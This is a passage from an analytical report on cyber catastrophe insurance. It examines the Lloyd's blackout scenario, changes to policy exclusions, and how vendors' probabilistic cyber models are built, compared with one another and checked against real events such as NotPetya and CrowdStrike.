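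These policies also cover only named causes: fire, lightning, explosion and aircraft impact. The Cambridge team wrote fire and explosions into the attack so that claims would be easier to defend, and assumed that insurers would pay for burnt-out generators as fire damage. They assumed no payment where a policy excluded malicious cyber attacks or covered only damage within a few miles of the insured site. If insurers lost the disputes that the team expected them to win, S1 would cost at least another $5.5 billion. If they avoided every suppliers-extension claim, it would cost $6.8 billion less. Depending on these disputes alone, the cost could range from about $14.6 billion to $26.9 billion.

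Courts have ruled inconsistently on such claims. After the 2003 blackout, one court required Liberty Mutual to pay the supermarket group Wakefern for spoiled food, while other courts rejected similar claims against Hartford Steam Boiler.

The insurance claims from lawsuits are harder to believe. In S1, the team expected shareholders to sue the directors of about 260 companies in the region, each without power for more than five weeks. But the restoration curves cover only 30 days, and by then hardly anyone is still without power.

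The insured share of about 9%, falling to 7%, is measured against GDP at risk. Against lost sector revenue, the shares are 35%, 31% and 32%. Comparing the 9% with Hurricane Katrina's 40% would be misleading, because the Katrina figure compares claims with damage and does not count five years of lost growth. About $6 billion of the S1 claims are lawsuit payments, which mostly move money from insurers to claimants and are not lost output.

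None of these totals counts deaths, although the scenario describes them. Heat kills older people in nursing homes, hospital generators fail, road accidents and riots injure people, and a chemical leak into the water supply makes 10,000 people ill. Lloyd's left injury and death claims out of the insured loss because it did not expect them to be large, and GDP at risk reflects a death only through lost work and spending. Lloyd's also gives no death toll, so a reader cannot tell whether the blackout kills dozens of people or thousands.

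### How policy wording has changed

In 2015, many property policies did not mention cyber attacks. Customers could assume they had cover while insurers assumed they did not, and an insurer might have collected no premium for the risk. The industry calls this "silent" cyber cover. The S1 estimate depends on it, since policies for property damage and the resulting loss of business account for about $15 billion of the $21.4 billion.

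Lloyd's began to end the ambiguity in 2020 by phasing in a rule that every policy must either state that it covers cyber attacks or exclude them (Insurance Journal, *Lloyd's Insurers Must Exclude Catastrophic State-Backed Cyber-Attacks*, 2022). Insurers can choose either, and the rule binds only those at Lloyd's. If property insurers all chose exclusion, much of the $15 billion would fall on the companies that lost power. Insurers would still pay some of it, because in the scenario the generating companies sue their equipment and software suppliers for whatever their own insurers do not pay, and recover about 90% of it from the suppliers' liability insurers.

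Under a second rule, in force from 31 March 2023, standalone cyber-attack policies at Lloyd's must exclude losses from state-backed attacks unless Lloyd's agrees otherwise (Clifford Chance, *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion*, 2023). According to the law firm Browne Jacobson, the exclusion must cover war, declared or not, and state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security. Lloyd's was worried that such attacks could spread widely without any physical war and cost more than insurers could pay. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Providing clarity on cyber and US excess casualty cyber clauses* (2023) points insurers to model wordings that satisfy both rules. Insurers outside Lloyd's may use different terms, though Clifford Chance notes that Munich Re, one of the largest cyber insurers, supported the change.

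A blackout of New York and Washington could well meet the exclusion's test of impairing a state, and *Business Blackout* names state-sponsored teams among the few groups able to carry out the attack. But in the scenario, suspicion falls on a few hostile countries and investigators never identify the attacker. King & Wood Mallesons' *Lloyd's of London announces cyber-attack insurance exclusions for "state backed cyber-attack"* points out that when no government attributes an attack, the insurer has to prove who was behind it. Insurers therefore probably couldn't rely on the exclusion, though a public accusation by the US government could change that.

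The second rule would also matter less than the first in this scenario, because most of the claims arise under property and liability policies rather than standalone cyber cover. Neither rule changes the economic loss. The 2015 estimate of $21.4 billion in insured losses depends on the policy wording of that year, so repeating the exercise today with the same blackout would give a different number.

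The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act allows the US Treasury to reimburse insurers for most of their losses above a threshold (85% in 2015) if officials certify an attack as terrorism. The Cambridge team gave the attackers no evident political aim so that officials would not certify the attack and private insurers would bear all the insured losses.

### Is it a 1-in-200 event?

Lloyd's describes the blackout as improbable but "within the benchmark return period of 1:200", the standard insurers' capital must meet. It supports this with an exceedance-probability curve that the Cambridge team fitted to 1,102 US outages from 2002 to 2014. On the curve, the 1-in-50 outage leaves 45 TWh undelivered, the 1-in-100 outage 89 TWh and the 1-in-200 outage 178 TWh. The undelivered electricity doubles whenever the return period doubles, as in a power law with an exponent of 1.

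At peak demand, S1 loses 18.5 TWh, S2 39.5 TWh and X1 67.7 TWh. All three are below the 1-in-100 level, and only X1 is above the 1-in-50 level. Elsewhere, Lloyd's says the team sized the variants to match accidental or weather-related losses with return periods of 50, 100 and 200 years, but on the appendix's curve, outages this large would happen more than twice as often as those return periods imply.

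The curve itself is doubtful because it rests on 13 years of data, some of which cannot be right. Seven of the ten largest outages, ranked by undelivered electricity, are thunderstorm entries from July 2012. One of them records a loss of 330,000 MW and 153 million customers without power in one of the two regions, although the two together have a peak demand of 194,000 MW and a population of 93 million. The customer figure appears to come from the same error, since the team estimated missing customer numbers from lost capacity. Without those entries, the largest outage on the list would be the 3.7 TWh from Hurricane Ike, and S1 would probably look much rarer than the curve implies.

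Even with cleaner data, the curve would show only how often storms, accidents and other failures cause blackouts of a given size. The scenario's probability depends on how often people decide to cause a blackout, succeed, and do this much damage. Lloyd's discussed the possible attackers but did not estimate a yearly rate. It judged that criminals would find easier ways to make money, activists lack the resources, terrorists have usually preferred attacks that kill many people, and governments have the skill but fear American retaliation.

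*Business Blackout* therefore gives a loss for one event but not the rate needed to place it on a loss curve. If attacks like S1 happened once in 200 years, they would add about $107 million to insurers' average annual loss. At once in 10,000 years, they would add about $2 million, and the scenario gives no reason to prefer either figure. Even a well-estimated rate for one attack would not show whether an insurer had enough capital, because the 1-in-200 standard applies to all of an insurer's risks combined.

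The scenario is good at tracing how claims from one event accumulate across lines of insurance. The Cambridge team found some increase in claims in 32 lines, including film, event and equine insurance. An insurer that tracked only its cyber policies would miss most of these increases. The finding holds whether the attack is a 1-in-100 event or a 1-in-10,000 one.

### Realistic Disaster Scenarios

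Lloyd's routinely uses scenarios as a control on its members. The market consists of syndicates, groups of investors that sell insurance separately, and a single disaster could cause losses for many of them at once. *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)*, a page from Lloyd's, describes three sets of events for which syndicates must estimate their losses. The first set is compulsory for all syndicates and includes windstorms in Florida, Europe and Japan, earthquakes in California and Japan, a UK flood, terrorism and cyber risks. Lloyd's adds up the results to estimate what each event would cost the whole market. For the second set, each syndicate defines two events of its own, to catch large exposures that the common list misses. The third set covers more specialised events, such as an aviation collision or the loss of satellites, which syndicates must report only if the estimated loss is above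 a threshold.

Lloyd's uses the estimates to limit how much business a syndicate can take on. Under its guidance for 2026, a syndicate with its own internal model should not lose more in a scenario than 80% of the sum of its required capital and expected profit before reinsurance, or 30% after it. If that sum is £100 million, the syndicate could lose £80 million in the cyber scenario, provided that its reinsurers would cover at least £50 million of the loss. Lloyd's can apply this limit without knowing how likely the attack is. But whoever writes the scenario decides how severe it is, and a milder one lets every syndicate sell more cyber insurance.

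For windstorms, a syndicate can check the scenario against a catastrophe model and see roughly where it falls on the loss curve. Syndicates have no such check for cyber scenarios, which also go out of date. Lloyd's has since developed global scenarios for payments systems and pandemics, and it is revising the compulsory cyber events. Insurance Times reports that Rachel Turk, Lloyd's chief of market performance, said in a second-quarter message that Lloyd's was replacing one of these events, probably by the fourth quarter, because the ways a cyber loss can arise keep changing. The cyber scenario loss a syndicate reports can therefore change from one year to the next even if the syndicate sells no new policies.

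## How probabilistic cyber catastrophe models are built

Lloyd's could estimate the cost of its blackout scenario but not how often such a blackout would happen. Vendors of cyber catastrophe models give every event a yearly rate as well as a loss, so an insurer can simulate thousands of years of cyber losses on its own policies. CyberCube released version 6 of its model, Portfolio Manager, in July 2025. Moody's, which owns Risk Management Solutions, released version 10 of RMS Cyber Solutions in 2026, and Guidewire sells a model named Cyence. Vendors keep many of their parameters private, but CyberCube and Moody's have described most of the steps in building their models.

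### The events

Each vendor categorizes cyber catastrophes differently. When the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter ran all three models on one portfolio in 2023, it had to regroup their events into malware, data theft and cloud failures, according to *The Art (and Peril) of Modeling Catastrophic Cyber Risk*, a post by Coalition, a cyber insurer with its own model.

The most detailed public account of one model is Guy Carpenter and CyberCube's *Looking Beyond the Clouds* (2019). It describes 23 classes of event, each of which starts with a failure at a "single point of failure", a product or company on which many others rely. The two firms ran the model on a synthetic portfolio that stood for all standalone US cyber policies, with $2.6 billion of premium. Five classes produced about 75% of the average annual loss:

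| Event | Insured loss | Share from lost business | Share from investigation and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data loss through a flaw in a leading operating system | $23.8bn | 94% | 4% |
| Data loss at a leading cloud provider | $22.2bn | 84% | 13% |
| Data theft from a leading email provider | $19.1bn | 9% | 65% |
| Long outage at a leading cloud provider | $14.3bn | 92% | 5% |
| Ransomware at a leading cloud provider | $11.5bn | 49% | 48% |

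These must be severe versions of each event. The email theft is the most likely of the five, but its loss exceeds the whole portfolio's 1-in-200 loss of $16.1 billion.

A further class is the failure or corruption of a more specialised supplier. CyberCube's *Defining the Possible Part 3 of 3* gives the example of SolarWinds, a software company whose update attackers altered in 2020 before it went out to customers. According to the same post, CyberCube's modellers write an event by choosing an attacker, a target, an objective and a vulnerability, and then estimating the impact and the financial consequences. Impact covers how many companies the event reaches, how long it lasts and how intense it is. Details about the attacker affect the modelled loss only through these numbers and the event's rate.

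Cloud outages and contagious malware drive the largest losses in Moody's model. Earlier versions treated cloud events as accidental outages, but Moody's has rebuilt these events to cover more malicious ones (Uddagiri, *Introducing Moody's RMS Cyber Solutions Version 10.0*).

### Which companies depend on what

Cyber modellers need to know which cloud provider, operating system and suppliers a company uses, much as hurricane modellers need to know where a house stands. CyberCube keeps a dataset on millions of companies for this purpose. Some of the information comes from outside scans of a company's internet-facing systems and some, as Pain describes, from software installed on the company's own network. Internal data is better, but an insurer can collect it only from customers who consent. Moody's uses Orbis, its database of companies, to help estimate how much each business sector depends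 on the cloud. Version 10 of its model adds data from the security-ratings firm BitSight on how companies spread their cloud use.

*Reducing Cyber Catastrophe Risk* (Asiedu, Fullam and colleagues), CyberCube's own study of version 6, concedes that insurers often have difficulty identifying all the technology a customer uses, so it covers only cloud providers and operating systems. Missing simpler data can also change results. Coalition cites tests by the broker Gallagher Re on five models, in which removing details such as a customer's name or industry changed some models' results by between −55% and +35%.

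### How many it reaches, and for how long

Only some of the companies that use a failed product suffer a loss. For malware, the share depends heavily on when the attack happens. Moody's *Cyber is uncertain, probabilistic and chaotic* describes a flaw that exposes a million companies on the day it becomes known and far fewer over the following weeks, as they install the fix. If half the remaining companies installed it every 30 days, an attack on day 60 could reach only 250,000. Since version 7, Moody's model has adjusted each company's malware risk for how quickly it patches.

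Where no data exist, vendors ask experts. CyberCube and Munich Re's *Key Insights Into Systemic Cyber Risk* reports a 2025 survey of 93 cybersecurity specialists. They thought severe malware could infect 25% of systems worldwide, though defences would limit full compromise to about 15%. An insurer that used 25% as the share of customers with a serious claim would expect two-thirds more claims than one that used 15%.

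Version 6 of CyberCube's model lets an insurer rate each customer's patching, its backups and how well it divides its network into separate parts. Asiedu and colleagues compared a portfolio in which every company was "Advanced" on these measures with one in which every company was "Basic":

| Measure | Cut in 1-in-200 loss, widespread ransomware | Cut in 1-in-200 loss, widespread outage | Cut in 1-in-200 loss, all events |
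|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | 40% | none | 16% |
| Divided networks | 40% | none | 16% |
| Backups | 48% | 22% | 37% |
| All three | 80% | 22% | 57% |

The three cuts for ransomware combine almost as if each applied to the loss left by the others, since 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.52 is 0.19, a cut of 81%. The measures help less in an outage because a customer can do little to repair someone else's data centre. These figures are model outputs, not observed savings, so they reflect how well CyberCube believes defences work in a catastrophe. Also, no portfolio is entirely Basic or entirely Advanced.

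Outage length varies by customer as well as by event. In the 2019 study, a long cloud outage lasted from days to weeks, depending on each customer's backup arrangements.

### A worked example

Every input in this example is invented. An insurer covers 900 small firms, each with annual revenue of $20 million and a policy limit of $1 million, and 100 large firms, each with annual revenue of $2 billion and a limit of $5 million. The event is an accidental failure of one region of a cloud provider, "Provider A", that lasts two to five days. The modeller uses three days as the typical length.

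1. 30% of the firms run on that region, which makes 270 small firms and 30 large ones.
2. 60% of those have no working backup elsewhere, so the outage stops 162 small firms and 18 large ones.
3. The policies have a waiting period of 12 hours, during which the insurer pays nothing. Of the 72 hours, 60 count, or 2.5 days.
4. Each firm loses insured income worth 15% of its daily revenue, because some of its sales continue and others are only postponed. Over 2.5 days that comes to about $20,500 for a small firm and $2.05 million for a large one.
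5. Neither amount reaches the policy limit, so the insurer pays $3.3 million to the small firms and $37.0 million to the large ones.

The event also needs a rate. Suppose that the region has an outage of eight hours or more once in five years, and that the frequency of outages longer than *t* hours falls in proportion to *t*^(−1.5). The rate of outages between 48 and 120 hours is then

0.2 × (6^(−1.5) − 15^(−1.5)) ≈ 0.010 a year.

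That completes one row of the event table:

| Event | Yearly rate | Firms stopped | Average loss | Maximum loss | Rate × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A, region 1, accidental outage of 2–5 days | 0.010 | 180 | $40.3m | $420m | $0.4m |

The maximum assumes that all 300 firms using the region claim their full limits. Other rows would cover shorter and longer outages, malicious ones, other regions and other providers. Insurers also use rows like this after real events. *Cyber catastrophe modeling for DyGIST* (Lister, Lawrence and Ali) describes how Moody's responded when a region of Amazon Web Services (AWS) failed in October 2025. It sent clients a weighted selection of events from its catalogue that resembled the outage, and clients ran those events against their own policies.

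Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter most:

| Change | Average loss | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40.3m | 0.010 |
| Waiting period of 24 hours | $32.3m | 0.010 |
| 40% of firms on the region, not 30% | $53.8m | 0.010 |
| Outage of five days | $72.6m | 0.010 |
| Outage frequency falls as *t*^(−1) | $40.3m | 0.020 |
| Outage frequency falls as *t*^(−2) | $40.3m | 0.005 |

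The last two rows differ only in an exponent, which a modeller would have to estimate from a handful of outages. The event is about 1-in-50 in the first of these rows and about 1-in-215 in the second. If this were the insurer's only event, the 1-in-200 loss would be $40.3 million in the first case and zero in the second.

The waiting period removes most short outages. An outage of 15 hours, the length Uddagiri gives for the AWS failure, would cost this insurer about $2 million. Policy limits flatten the curve at the high end. In a ten-day outage, each large firm would lose $7.8 million and collect $5 million, which reduces the insurer's loss from $153 million to $103 million. Limits probably explain part of why the loss on the 2019 curve rises only from $14.6 billion at 1-in-100 to $16.1 billion at 1-in-200, when it would double on a power law with an exponent of 1.

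### Where the rates come from

With no extreme cyber catastrophe on record to count, vendors combine several substitutes.

The method most familiar to actuaries is scaling up from small incidents, as in the example. They fit distributions to actual claims and extend them to sizes that no claim has reached. Pain reports that some of the fitted curves have tails so heavy that they have no finite mean or variance. Another problem is that ordinary claims mostly come from attacks on one company at a time, and their frequency may have little to do with how often a cloud provider fails.

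Near misses are closer to the events of interest. The SolarWinds attackers were spying, and the loss would have been far larger if they had wanted to destroy data. NotPetya, the 2017 malware that caused the largest insured cyber loss so far, exploited flaws for which a fix already existed, and it could have done more damage without one. A modeller can estimate the cost of these worse versions quite carefully, but their rate is harder to estimate. It equals the rate of near misses times the chance that one turns out badly, and the historical record contains almost no information about that chance. If a near miss comes every five years, a one-in-20 chance gives a rate of 0.01 a year and a one-in-100 chance gives 0.002.

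That leaves a good deal to expert judgement. Insurance Portal's *Systemic cyber risk remains poorly defined* quotes CyberCube and Munich Re describing their survey as the best attempt so far to put numbers on plausible worst cases. The judgement of the vendors' customers also affects the models. According to Pain, one vendor calibrates its modelled losses with a panel of market experts, and another has indicated that market sentiment drove changes in its largest modelled losses. This is somewhat circular, since insurers buy the models to test their own opinions.

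The last substitute is reasoning about attackers. Guy Carpenter and CyberCube compare it with terrorism modelling, in which the probability of an attack depends on intent and capability. A simple version multiplies the number of groups able to carry out an attack, how often each would try, and how often an attempt would succeed. With invented figures of five groups, one attempt per group every 50 years and a one-in-20 success rate, the result is

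5 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.005 a year.

CyberCube sorts attackers into eight classes, and in version 6 a well-defended company faces fewer of them because fewer have the skill to get in. Attackers' motives also affect which events dominate. For example, the 2019 study estimated that ransomware, which earns attackers money, was four times as likely as other outages at a cloud provider. Moody's updated its estimates of how attackers behave in version 10, including how quickly they can exploit a new flaw, a change it attributes partly to AI tools.

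This reasoning works best for criminals, who attack often enough to reveal what they want. It is weaker for governments, which could stop holding back against all their targets at once in a war. A constant yearly attack rate averages over peace and war, so it would be too high in most years and far too low in a year of war.

### What replaces geography

Florida has the world's largest concentration of natural-catastrophe risk but accounts for only 10.8% of US homeowners' premiums, so a property insurer can find most of its customers elsewhere. Asiedu and colleagues contrast this with technology, where Windows has an estimated 72% of the desktop market and AWS 31% of the cloud market. Over half of the cloud use in CyberCube's model is in US regions, some of it by foreign companies.

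CyberCube measured the diversification benefit of spreading an insurer's policies in different ways. It compared the probable maximum loss of a mixed portfolio with the sum of the probable maximum losses of its parts. If the 1-in-200 loss is $1,000 for one part, $600 for another, and $1,400 for the two together, the benefit is 1 − 1,400/1,600, or 12.5%.

| Policies spread across | Largest benefit | Return period of largest benefit | Benefit at 1-in-200 |
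|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 11% | 25 years | 2% |
| Revenue bands | 17% | 65 years | 13% |
| Industries | 27% | 140 years | 23% |
| Countries, revenue bands and industries | 38% | 170 years | 33% |
| Technology providers | 38% | 229 years | 37% |
| All of the above | 42% | 242 years | 41% |

Spreading policies geographically helps with moderate events, many of which are regional, but hardly at all with the largest ones, which are global. At the 1-in-200 loss level, where insurers set their capital, spreading policies across technology providers helps most. Also diversifying by country, company size and industry raises the benefit at that level by only four percentage points, presumably because these factors matter largely through the technology a company uses.

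The 38% comes from combining groups such as companies that use only AWS and companies that use only Microsoft Azure. The portfolios were hypothetical, and Asiedu and colleagues warn that insurers may not be able to achieve the full benefits. An insurer would have to know which provider each customer uses, find enough customers that rely on only one, and then turn away good business to keep the groups balanced. Including customers of smaller cloud providers diversifies a portfolio less than the number of those providers would imply, because many of them run on AWS, Azure or Google infrastructure.

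### Why revenue matters so much

In the worked example, the 18 large firms are 10% of the firms that the outage stops but account for 92% of the loss. Lost income is roughly proportional to revenue, so an error in a firm's recorded revenue carries over to its estimated loss. Large companies also buy higher limits and move more of their systems to the cloud. In the 2019 portfolio, companies with revenue above $1 billion held 20% of the policies, paid 57% of the premium, and accounted for about 75% of the insured loss.

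A Guy Carpenter study, republished by ICMIF, a federation of mutual insurers, found that revenue was the main reason three vendors' models disagreed about average losses, and that it mattered even more for extreme losses. Industry and country mattered less for extreme losses than for average ones. When an event reaches nearly every company, a company's losses depend mainly on its size, and it makes little difference whether it is a bank or a retailer.

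Coalition argues that revenue bands and locations are poor substitutes for knowing which technologies companies have in common, and that relying on them can distort or inflate the results. Coalition has an interest in saying so, since it sells insurance partly on the strength of its own technology data, but the argument is sound as far as it goes. A company's revenue helps a modeller estimate how much it would lose in an outage, but is of little use in estimating whether it would have one.

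### Between ordinary claims and catastrophes

Insurers usually model ordinary claims with statistics of past losses, and model catastrophes with an event set. Some attacks fall between the two. In 2024, attackers breached AT&T, Ticketmaster, Santander and many other customers of Snowflake, a data storage and analysis company, without bringing down Snowflake itself. The customers they reached had set up the service in a particular way.

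The Cyber Industry Steering Group's *Multi-client targeted attacks*, a 2026 paper by the insurer AXIS, the broker Gallagher, Moody's and Munich Re, uses its title term for attacks that cause very large losses at a small number of companies with something in common. The most obvious link is a shared product, but it can also be an industry, a political cause or a side in a war. Cyber insurance can be the link too, since criminals may look for lists of insured companies, believing they are more likely to pay. Successful attacks also encourage similar ones, as in the 2025 attacks on the British retailers Marks & Spencer, Co-op and Harrods.

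Such attacks can matter as much as a cloud outage. If attackers shut down five of the large firms in the worked example for long enough to exhaust their limits, the insurer would pay $25 million, more than half the cost of the outage that stopped 180 firms. For a large, varied insurer, the steering group expects these losses to appear at short return periods, where they threaten a year's earnings more than solvency. For an insurer that specialises in one industry, they could dominate the tail. Insurance Business' *Beazley, Munich Re, Gallagher Re unveil cyber risk model for malware events* describes the three companies' model, in which targeted malware would generally not produce insured losses on the scale of self-spreading malware. That result is compatible with large losses for a specialist insurer because it concerned the whole market.

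Event sets leave out many of these attacks because there are too many to list. With 20 industries, 30 countries, four size bands and 100 pieces of software, there are 240,000 combinations, and a modeller would need a rate for each. The steering group adds that insurers tend to dismiss such events as unreasonable because few have experienced one.

Version 10 of Moody's model includes one catalogue of multi-client attacks and another of failures at named technology providers. Like the Lloyd's blackout, each event in these catalogues has a loss but no rate of occurrence, so an insurer has to decide where the event belongs on its loss curve.

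## How well cyber models agree with each other and with real events

Insurers check a cyber catastrophe model's loss curve against other vendors' models run on the same policies and against actual losses. Most published checks compare models with each other, because large cyber losses are rare.

### Comparing the vendors' curves

The first side-by-side test took place at a modelling conference in London in 2019 and covered 46 US companies. The vendors, which included RMS, Guidewire, CyberCube, Corax and Kovrr, produced 1-in-100 losses that differed by a factor of 4.1, excluding one outlier. RMS suspected that the lowest estimates came from a vendor that extrapolated from past incidents. Extrapolating from past cloud failures in the same way would imply that an extreme cloud outage is impossible. The vendors also used different company data. Their estimates of one company's annual revenue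 ranged from $750 million to $75 billion, enough to change its modelled loss of income a hundredfold before policy limits apply. RMS had reason to stress both points because it took part in the test and supplies company data to insurers.

In 2019, Guy Carpenter and CyberCube estimated a 1-in-100 loss to US cyber insurers at $14.6 billion. They used only CyberCube's model, so the estimate is not evidence of how well different vendors' models agree.

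Guy Carpenter's *Behind the Firewall* (2025) makes a much larger comparison. The broker assembled policies to represent all cyber insurance sold worldwide in 2024, with $16.6 billion of premium, and ran them through version 5.5 of CyberCube's model, version M7 of Guidewire's Cyence and version 8 of Moody's model.

| Region | Return period | CyberCube | Cyence | Moody's | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
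| World | 50 years | $24.9bn | $9.3bn | $6.7bn | 3.7 |
| World | 200 years | $45.6bn | $24.1bn | $20.1bn | 2.3 |
| North America | 50 years | $15.5bn | $5.7bn | $3.8bn | 4.1 |
| North America | 200 years | $29.3bn | $15.6bn | $13.5bn | 2.2 |
| Europe | 50 years | $4.1bn | $2.4bn | $2.0bn | 2.0 |
| Europe | 200 years | $7.8bn | $5.8bn | $4.2bn | 1.8 |
| Asia-Pacific | 50 years | $5.6bn | $1.0bn | $1.9bn | 5.6 |
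| Asia-Pacific | 200 years | $8.9bn | $2.3bn | $5.1bn | 3.9 |

CyberCube's 1-in-50 global loss, about $25 billion, is larger than the 1-in-200 global loss in either of the other models. A loss at least that large therefore has a 2% chance each year in CyberCube's model and less than a 0.5% chance in the other two, a difference of more than fourfold.

The curves also differ in shape. Between 1-in-50 and 1-in-200, the worldwide loss grows 1.8 times in CyberCube's model, 2.6 times in Cyence and 3.0 times in Moody's. If the curves were power laws, their exponents would be about 2.3, 1.5 and 1.3, so Moody's, which has the lowest losses, would have the heaviest tail. If those slopes continued, Moody's curve would overtake CyberCube's at about 1-in-2,000, though policy limits would probably flatten both before then.

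The models also disagree on how much an insurer reduces its risk by selling in more regions. Moody's worldwide 1-in-200 loss is 13% lower than the sum of its regional 1-in-200 losses, which is $23.2 billion including the rest of the world. The reduction is about 3% for CyberCube and under 1% for Cyence. Guy Carpenter thought none of the models varied enough between regions to reflect what cyber events really cost there. CyberCube has since added more geographic variation in cloud outages and the spread of malware, according to InsurTech Insights' *CyberCube Launches Portfolio Manager Version 6*, so the regional figures may be out of date.

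Guy Carpenter set all three models to calculate lost business from profit margins and matched their assumptions about backups and patching. Without these adjustments, the gaps would probably have been wider.

The gap between vendors has not narrowed. In Guy Carpenter's 2023 exercise, which used older versions of the same models, estimates of the worldwide 1-in-200 loss ranged from $15.6 billion to $33.4 billion. The highest was 2.1 times the lowest, compared with 2.3 times in the later exercise. Modelled losses rose along the whole curve between the two exercises, although no cyber catastrophe happened in that time. Guy Carpenter attributes the rise partly to changes in the models and partly to insurers' larger exposure, as more big companies bought more cover with lower deductibles.

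But CyberCube's estimates have fallen relative to premium. Its 1-in-200 loss was 6.2 times premium in the 2019 US study and 2.8 times for North America in 2024. Insurers raised prices steeply in 2021 and 2022, which may explain the whole fall.

### Which inputs cause the differences

Guy Carpenter's *Under the Lens*, from June 2023, traces the disagreement to particular inputs. For each policy in a sample of 50,000, the team obtained an average annual loss from all three models and divided the standard deviation of the three results by their mean. Average annual losses of $1,000, $2,000 and $3,000, for example, would give a ratio of 0.5. The team then trained a machine-learning model to predict this ratio from the firm's characteristics and policy terms, so it could study one input while holding the others constant.

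Annual revenue was the best predictor of disagreement between the models. On a scale where revenue scores 100, industry scored 56, cover for regulatory fines 36, country 15 and number of employees 5. The models differed most on firms with revenue below $5 million, because vendors have little data on them and fill the gaps with different assumptions. They also differed notably on shops and restaurants, largely because CyberCube's events include fraud through payment processors, which causes heavy losses for retailers.

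Guy Carpenter's *Refocusing the Lens* (2024) ran the same policies through newer versions of the models and added the tail value at risk at 1-in-100 and 1-in-200. Revenue influences the disagreement between models even more in the tail, but for a different reason. Small firms drive the disagreement about average losses, whereas most of a catastrophic loss falls on large companies. Vendors know a good deal about those companies but disagree about the worst event that could strike many of them at once.

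The vendors had also revised their estimates of extreme losses in opposite directions. Guidewire removed some of the most severe events from Cyence to keep its extremes plausible, which lowered its loss curve considerably. CyberCube increased the number of companies that its largest events reach, which raised its extreme losses. In the 2025 comparison, Guy Carpenter again found that the models' results differed mainly because of the average share of companies an event reaches, and partly because of how often events happen. The models differed most on cloud failures, which cost about as much as malware in CyberCube's model and far less in Moody's. They differed least on data theft, which has many precedents.

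### Convergence or imitation

*Under the Lens* described the models as gradually converging as more data became available. Nine months later, Guy Carpenter wrote that the losses were "not necessarily converging". Convergence would be reassuring only if the vendors had reached the same answer independently.

Some of the agreement seems to come from evidence. The vendors' views of ransomware moved closer together after claims showed that attacks had become more frequent. Part of the change was only in classification, however, because CyberCube began to treat ransom payments as a separate type of cover, as the other vendors already did. Guidewire lowered its losses for small and medium-sized firms in response to research and "market feedback". If all the vendors listen to the same insurers, their curves can move towards the insurers' shared opinion without anyone learning more about the risk.

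Borrowing from a common source can have the same effect. The malware model that Beazley, Gallagher Re and Munich Re jointly built is free for the industry to use, and users can substitute their own assumptions. Moneycab's *Beazley, Gallagher Re und Munich Re erweitern Modell zur Bewertung von Cyberrisiken* reports that the three companies have extended it to cover firms that lose business when a supplier fails. An open model makes assumptions easier to criticise, but vendors that borrow from it will agree partly because they share its assumptions.

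The formula for correlated losses in an insurer's portfolio also applies to errors in models. Averaging three estimates with errors of the same size cuts the typical error by 42% if the errors are independent, but by only 7% if they have a correlation of 0.8.

### The largest real events

No cyber event has cost insurers anything close to the tail losses in these models.

| Event | Estimated loss |
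|---|---|
| NotPetya malware, 2017 | Economic: up to $10bn. Insured: over $3bn |
| Theft of data through MOVEit, a file-transfer product, 2023 | Insured: $500m (preliminary) |
| Ransomware at Change Healthcare, a US payments platform, 2024 | Insured: $50m (preliminary) |
| Attacks on Marks & Spencer, Co-op and Harrods, 2025 | Economic: $367m–$600m |
| Attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Economic: $2.58bn |
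| Microsoft 365 outage, 2026 | Insured: $100m–$1bn (projected) |

The lowest 1-in-50 loss in the 2025 comparison is $6.7 billion, so in all three models an insured loss the size of NotPetya's $3 billion is more frequent than 1-in-50. Guy Carpenter and CyberCube expected most of the NotPetya loss to fall on policies that insurers had not written with cyber attacks in mind, and some insurers were contesting those claims. Many victims had little or no cyber insurance. This makes NotPetya an awkward test of the models, since a model of standalone cyber policies could have modelled the malware accurately and still missed most of the insured loss.

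Models need to estimate both how many companies an event reaches and how much each one loses, and the average loss per company has varied widely between real events. MOVEit affected about 2,620 organisations, according to Guy Carpenter, which works out at an average insured loss of roughly $190,000. Change Healthcare affected about 63,000, with an average insured loss of roughly $800. Many of those organisations probably had no cover or lost less than their deductible. A model that was right about the number of organisations in both cases could still have been wrong about the losses by a factor of more than 200.

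On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. Guy Carpenter says that 90% of the systems were working again within 12 hours, about as long as the waiting period in many policies, and that losses were lower than the market first feared. It also noted that vendors offered little modelling of non-malicious events like this one, though Moody's did model accidental cloud outages. An insurer would therefore have struggled to find a comparable event in its vendor's event set, and so to assign the outage a return period.

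The CrowdStrike outage provides little evidence about the cost of a slower recovery. For the hypothetical insurer in the earlier worked example, a 15-hour cloud outage costs about $2 million and a three-day outage costs $40 million.

The largest single event of 2025 with a published estimate in the table was the attack on Jaguar Land Rover, which stopped production for five weeks. The UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre, cited by Uddagiri, called it the most economically damaging cyber event in British history. The disruption spread to a supplier base of more than 100,000 workers, but an event centred on one company does not necessarily produce claims on many cyber policies. In *What recent cyber incidents really taught us about cyber catastrophe risk*, Moody's risk-management director Mican warns that a widely reported attack on a famous victim does not automatically lead to large insured losses,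 and that most such events produce ordinary claims that insurers pay out of earnings.

Moody's also uses real events to check and recalibrate its model. According to Mican, the October 2025 failure of an Amazon Web Services region, which lasted about 14 hours, validated the cloud-dependency estimates that Moody's had introduced in version 9. The outage was a useful check on how companies depend on the cloud, but it did not test the model's large losses, which come from outages that last for days. Once a vendor has adjusted a model to fit an event, that event is also no longer an independent test of the model.

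The insured cost of an event can be hard to estimate even after it happens. *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments* (Willard, 2026) reports that the investment firm Euler ILS Partners put the insurance industry's loss from the 2026 outage at between $100 million and $1 billion, a tenfold range. By comparison, AIR's estimate for Hurricane Andrew, made within hours of the storm, was 16% below the eventual insured loss.

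A longer record exists for economic losses. *How Cyber Model Vendors See Their Role* (Johansmeyer, 2024) counts sixteen major cyber events since 1999, which cost about $260 billion after adjustment for inflation. The largest cost $65 billion. The paper also cites a Lloyd's analysis that put the insured share of large cyber events at 7% to 13%. At those shares, a repeat of the $65 billion event would cost insurers between $4.6 billion and $8.5 billion, which is close to the 1-in-50 losses of Moody's and Cyence and far below CyberCube's. This comparison is very rough because the insured share dates from around 2018 and companies have bought much more cyber insurance since.

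### Why quiet years prove little

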